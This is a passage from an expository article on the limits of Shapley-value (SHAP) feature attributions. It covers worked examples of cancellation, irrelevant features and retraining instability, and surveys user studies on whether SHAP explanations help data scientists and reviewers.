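The result is very different for a model that multiplies its features. Suppose it multiplies three independent features, each with mean 0. The expected output is 0 until all three are known, so the last feature revealed accounts for the whole output. Each feature is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the output. If the values are 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and every score is 1/3. With n such features, each gets 1/n of the output, whatever their values.

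Equal shares make some sense here, since doubling any one of the three values doubles the output. But adding 1 to the first value raises the output by only 0.1, while adding 1 to the third raises it by 10. The scores would not help someone find the change with the largest effect.

### Measuring what the scores leave out

In 2021, Kumar and colleagues introduced the Shapley residual to quantify this problem. When each player adds a fixed amount to any group, the players don't interact, and the Shapley value describes each player's contribution completely. A player's Shapley residual measures how far the real game departs from this case for that player.

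Their construction builds on work by Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst. Each group of features is a corner of a cube (or a higher-dimensional cube if there are more than three features), and an edge joins two groups that differ by one feature. For a given feature, the method labels each edge where that feature is added with the amount it adds, and labels every other edge 0. It then uses least squares to find the game whose differences between corners best match these labels. That game's value for the group of all features is the feature's Shapley value, and the remaining mismatch on the edges is its residual. If the feature adds the same amount to every group, the match is exact and the residual is zero.

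With two features, the size of the residual is half the difference between what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second.

The paper's example is an admissions model, f = g + d − 2dg, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. The model admits anyone with a score above 0. A woman applying to department 1 gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the model rejects her. A man applying to the same department gets −1 + 1 + 2 = 2, so the model admits him, which means gender decides the outcome.

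If g and d are independent and average 0, the average output is also 0. Knowing only that the applicant is a woman raises the expected output to 1, and adding her department brings it back to 0. The same happens if department comes first, so each feature adds 1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. These average to a Shapley value of 0 for both features. Both residuals are 1, which shows that the zeros result from cancellation.

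The total to divide in this example is 0, but the paper's second example has a nonzero total and uses real data, 20,560 records from an office room. A small decision tree predicts from the light level and the hour whether anyone is there. The average prediction is 0.24. Knowing that the light reading is 320 raises it by 0.16, to 0.40. But if the hour is already known to be 10, the same reading lowers the prediction by 0.24, from 0.25 to 0.01. The Shapley value of light is the average of +0.16 and −0.24, or −0.04. This small value makes light look unimportant, although its residual is 0.20.

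Residuals can also distinguish models that have the same scores. If three features are independent with mean 0, the models x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2·x2·x3 both give every feature a score of 1 at the point where all three equal 1. But in the second model, increasing x2 from that point has twice the effect of increasing x1. Only the second model has nonzero residuals, for x2 and x3.

A residual reflects interactions inside the model under the interventional value function, but under the conditional value function it also reflects correlations in the data. For the model x1 + 3·x2, with both features equal to 1 and a correlation of α, both conditional residuals are 2α, even though the model has no interactions. A large conditional residual therefore doesn't show whether it comes from interactions in the model or correlations in the data.

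An exact calculation must cover every group of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. With that many features, each residual is a list of between a million and a billion numbers.

Another answer to the same objection is to use interaction scores, which assign credit to pairs or larger groups of features as well as to single ones. SHAP's tree explainer, for example, can split each feature's score into a main effect and its interactions with every other feature. For the admissions decision, this would give gender a main effect of 1 and an interaction with department of −1, showing the influence that the single score hides.

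Pairwise interaction scores are more informative than a residual, which doesn't identify the other features involved. But 20 features form 190 pairs, and pairwise scores can miss interactions among three features. Kumar and colleagues showed that a residual can reveal an interaction that the Shapley-Taylor index, one method of scoring interactions, assigns only to the group of three. Interaction scores recover the lost information but make the explanation longer and more complicated.

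### Irrelevant features with high scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva made a different argument against Shapley values, based on logic. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

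*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the simplest counterexample. Here is its model with the adjustable parameter set to 1.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows are equally likely, and we want to explain the last one. When x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0. Knowing x1 alone raises it to 1, and knowing x2 alone raises it to 2. So x1 adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, which averages to a score of 0. The irrelevant x2 adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is 1. Because the features are independent, the choice of value function can't be the cause.

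Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such cases exist for yes-or-no models with any number of features above a minimum of two or three. In a follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease and the other for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one in 19.7% of cases for the first tree and 16.8% for the second. These percentages count every possible combination of feature values equally, so the rate among real patients could differ. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the argument and includes a model with continuous inputs and outputs.

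One objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In the table, x2 makes no difference when x1 is 1 but a large difference when x1 is 0, and a Shapley value takes both cases into account. Huang and Marques-Silva answered that irrelevant features are also never part of a smallest set of changes that alters the prediction, so a user who focused on them would be misled.

The rebuttal works better for the high score of x2 than for the zero given to x1. That zero arises from the same cancellation as in the admissions model, and a Shapley residual would flag it. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) draws a narrower conclusion from the counterexamples. It suggests applying Shapley's rule to a different game, built from the minimal sufficient sets, so that irrelevant features get a score of zero. On that reading, the fault lies in the value function, not Shapley's rule.

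### Rankings that change with retraining

These objections all concern explanations of a single, fixed model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, remain stable under retraining and include every feature at the same time. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

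If two features carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another may produce an equally good model that relies mainly on the second. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change between runs. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter for predicting an outcome, but not an outside auditor, who has to explain the one model that made the decisions and usually cannot retrain it.

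## What people need from explanations and what studies of users found

In the second half of their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues turned from the mathematics of Shapley values to the people who read them. They drew on three reasons that Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas had given for explaining automated decisions. An explanation can show respect for the person affected, teach that person how to get a different result, or let people debate whether the model's rules are justified. Kumar and colleagues argued that Shapley values are not well suited to any of these purposes, but added that many of their criticisms also apply to other explanation methods.

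### "Why P rather than Q?"

People may feel they are owed an explanation even if they can't act on it. It is hard to test whether an explanation meets that need, so Kumar and colleagues turned to research on what people accept as a good one. In a 2019 review of the social science, Tim Miller concluded that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may want to know why the lender turned her down but approved a colleague on similar pay.

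SHAP scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, so they help explain why someone got a particular score rather than the average one. But the average may not match any real case. If a model gives half of all applicants a score of 20 and the other half 80, the average is 50, which nobody receives, and an applicant with a 20 is unlikely to wonder why she didn't get a 50.

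Merrick and Taly, who defended interventional scores, proposed comparing the prediction with a chosen reference case. An applicant could then ask why her result differed from her colleague's. This is closer to how people ask for explanations, but someone has to choose the reference, and the method still runs the model on mixtures of two people's features, which may be impossible combinations.

Kumar and colleagues also objected to the averaging inside each Shapley value. The amount a feature adds to one group of features answers one contrastive question, and the Shapley value averages the answers for every group. People are more selective about what they include in an explanation. Miller's review describes a species of beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. To explain why one beetle has long wings and another does not, people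 prefer to cite the temperature, because long wings require that temperature but can develop with either mutation.

Kumar and colleagues did not put numbers on this example, but they are easy to add. Let a group of factors be worth 1 if it is enough to produce long wings and 0 otherwise. For a beetle with only the first mutation, the temperature and the mutation each get a score of 1/2. But temperature explains the whole difference between this beetle and an identical one living in the cold. The mutation explains the whole difference between this beetle and one at the same temperature with neither mutation, so a score of 1/2 is wrong for both comparisons.

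If the beetle has both mutations, temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The scores now rank temperature first, as people would. But the mutations still share a third of the credit, even though removing either one alone would not change the wings.

### Scores and recourse

Recourse is a change that a person could make to get a better decision. Kumar and colleagues used a one-feature model to show that a Shapley value can point in the wrong direction for someone seeking recourse. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2. Because the model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value is the whole difference from the average, +2.

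This person already has the highest score the model can give, and raising x to 2 would lower her score to 1. But because she has an above-average x and a large positive Shapley value, she might reasonably conclude that raising x further would raise her score.

The SHAP package can chart Shapley values for many people, and such a chart would show the peak at x = 1, but an applicant who receives only her own scores would not see it. Choosing a successful applicant as the reference case does not solve the problem for models with several features either, because the effect of changing one input to that applicant's value is only one of the amounts that the Shapley value averages. Other methods look for recourse directly by searching for changes that would produce the desired result, and some restrict the search to things that a person can change.

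### How data scientists use feature scores

In practice, people mostly use Shapley values to judge whether a model is acceptable. Kumar and colleagues argued that data scientists often misunderstand the scores and then interpret them as confirming what they already believe. Even someone who understood the scores would not get a direct answer to a specific question, such as whether a feature contains errors or whether the model relies on an accidental pattern. Kumar and colleagues supported their argument with four user studies, only two of which tested SHAP.

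One of the two studies was *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020). They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model trained on a version of the Adult Income data with deliberate faults. For example, the researchers had changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000, which made the predictions jump at that age. Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read it directly.

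On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues the researchers had planned for them to find, and only four of the 11 noticed the false ages. Yet their average confidence in their understanding of the charts was 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular, including one SHAP user who said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, 97 of whom saw SHAP charts. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across both tools, only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores in a single-prediction chart meant.

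The study is good evidence that experienced people misuse SHAP, but GAM users made many of the same mistakes, so Shapley values cannot be the only cause. SHAP users read the charts less accurately than GAM users and reported more mental effort, which is evidence against SHAP in particular. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two tools explained different models.

For *Trust in Data Science* (2018), Passi and Jackson studied a corporate data science team of eight to eleven people for six months while Passi worked at the company as a data scientist. Kumar and colleagues quoted Passi and Jackson's account of a meeting where managers decided that a model was useful after seeing a list of its most important features. Some features matched the managers' intuitions, which everyone took as a good sign. When others did not, a data scientist explained that models use "a lot of complex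 math" to find things people may not know, so the mismatches did not count against the model. Many methods can produce such a list, so the account is evidence about how people use feature scores in general.

### Checking a model's predictions

Of the four studies, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tests SHAP most directly. An alert is a case that a model has flagged, such as a possibly fraudulent payment, and a reviewer has to decide whether the model is right.

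In the first experiment, 102 students on a machine-learning course judged ten flagged cases from the Adult data. They saw each case first with only the model's confidence score and then with a SHAP explanation as well. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, which was not a significant difference. A further test indicated that any true difference was under five percentage points.

The second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate students, who judged predictions about whether school pupils would pass mathematics. Again there was no significant difference, but this result is much less informative because the estimate was so imprecise that SHAP could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them.

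SHAP affected how participants reasoned. In one pupil's case, 11 of the 29 people who saw the explanation mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. But drawing attention to a feature doesn't necessarily improve a decision. Few of the participants were experts in the subject, so the experiments don't show whether SHAP would help a professional who knows which reasons make sense.

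*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in a setting closer to professional work. Its researchers, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets, including one of real card payments. Reviewers saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in unknown features.

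No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest gains. Several versions made reviewers more confident. Conditional scores raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation. The researchers warned that the added confidence could lead people to rely too much on the model. Their claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence overstates the result, since the increase for one version was only 2%.

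Reviewers rated explanations clearest when the value function drew each unknown feature independently, even though this method produces many impossible inputs. Standard automated measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people would find clear.

### Can people follow a readable model?

If post-hoc explanations don't help, one alternative is to show people the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions.

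People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

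The extra information probably distracted them. In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. Kumar and colleagues cited the study as evidence that making a model interpretable does not always help. The study shows only that a similar problem could arise with Shapley values, which it did not test.

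For an earlier experiment of this kind, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features) and a small neural network with three hidden nodes. The researchers trained the models on made-up data so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

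Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for a given input. The decision tree appeared as a flow chart and the other models as arithmetic worksheets. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output, without giving space to redo the calculation. They said a defence lawyer would need both skills to check a client's risk score and argue about how small changes would affect it.

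| Correct answers, out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each of the first two tasks. For the neural network, people did no better than chance when the input changed, even though they could see every step of their earlier calculation. The results support the common belief that trees are easier to follow, but even with a tree, more than a third of people got at least one answer wrong.

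Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model needed to produce an output. Participants took longer when there were more operations, and with decision trees they were also less accurate. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two models. The flow chart may have been easier to use than the worksheets, so some of the tree's advantage may not come from the model itself. The study did not test SHAP or any other post-hoc explanation, but it tested whether people could predict the effect of a change, which they would need to do to find recourse.

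### Where explanations helped

Weerts and colleagues cited a 2014 experiment by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko in which Shapley-based explanations significantly improved people's performance on a different task, predicting a model's output. This does not contradict their own result, because someone can learn how a model behaves without being able to tell when it is wrong.

The way an explanation is presented can also affect how well people use it. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes a method that explains image models by giving Shapley values to shapes in the picture. When 43 people used the explanations to guess what an image showed, they were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% and 85.6% for two older SHAP methods. Grad-CAM, which does not use Shapley values, did slightly better, at 91.7%.

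*ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which a language model added written explanations to SHAP charts. Average clarity ratings rose from 1.55 for the charts alone to 3.28 with text adapted to the context. Participants who knew the subject well could already read the charts and preferred less text. Neither experiment tested whether people made better decisions, and the 2026 audit gives reason to doubt that clearer explanations are enough.

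Other kinds of explanation have improved decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that 48 people made fairer parole decisions when the AI's recommendations came with explanations based on formal definitions of fairness. These explanations addressed the specific question the researchers wanted people to consider, as Kumar and colleagues had recommended.

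*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. It reanalyses two experiments in which an AI helped people judge texts. All three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive writing, but explanations barely helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information that people did not already have. By this account, an explanation is most likely to help when it supplies information that the person lacks and needs for the decision.

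### Explanations and proxies in the AI Bill of Rights

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that Friedler co-wrote, was published in 2022 and states that people should be able to find out how and why an automated system reached a decision that affects them. Explanations should be technically valid and suited to their purpose and audience, so one meant for recourse may differ from one meant only to inform. In high-risk settings such as criminal justice, developers should use models that they can explain fully in advance, instead of interpreting decisions afterwards. The Blueprint also recommends testing for proxies by checking whether attributes in the data correlate with demographic information. Developers should remove any proxies they find or at least make sure the system does not give them undue weight. Checking attributes one at a time would miss features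 that reveal race only in combination, as gradient feature auditing also does.
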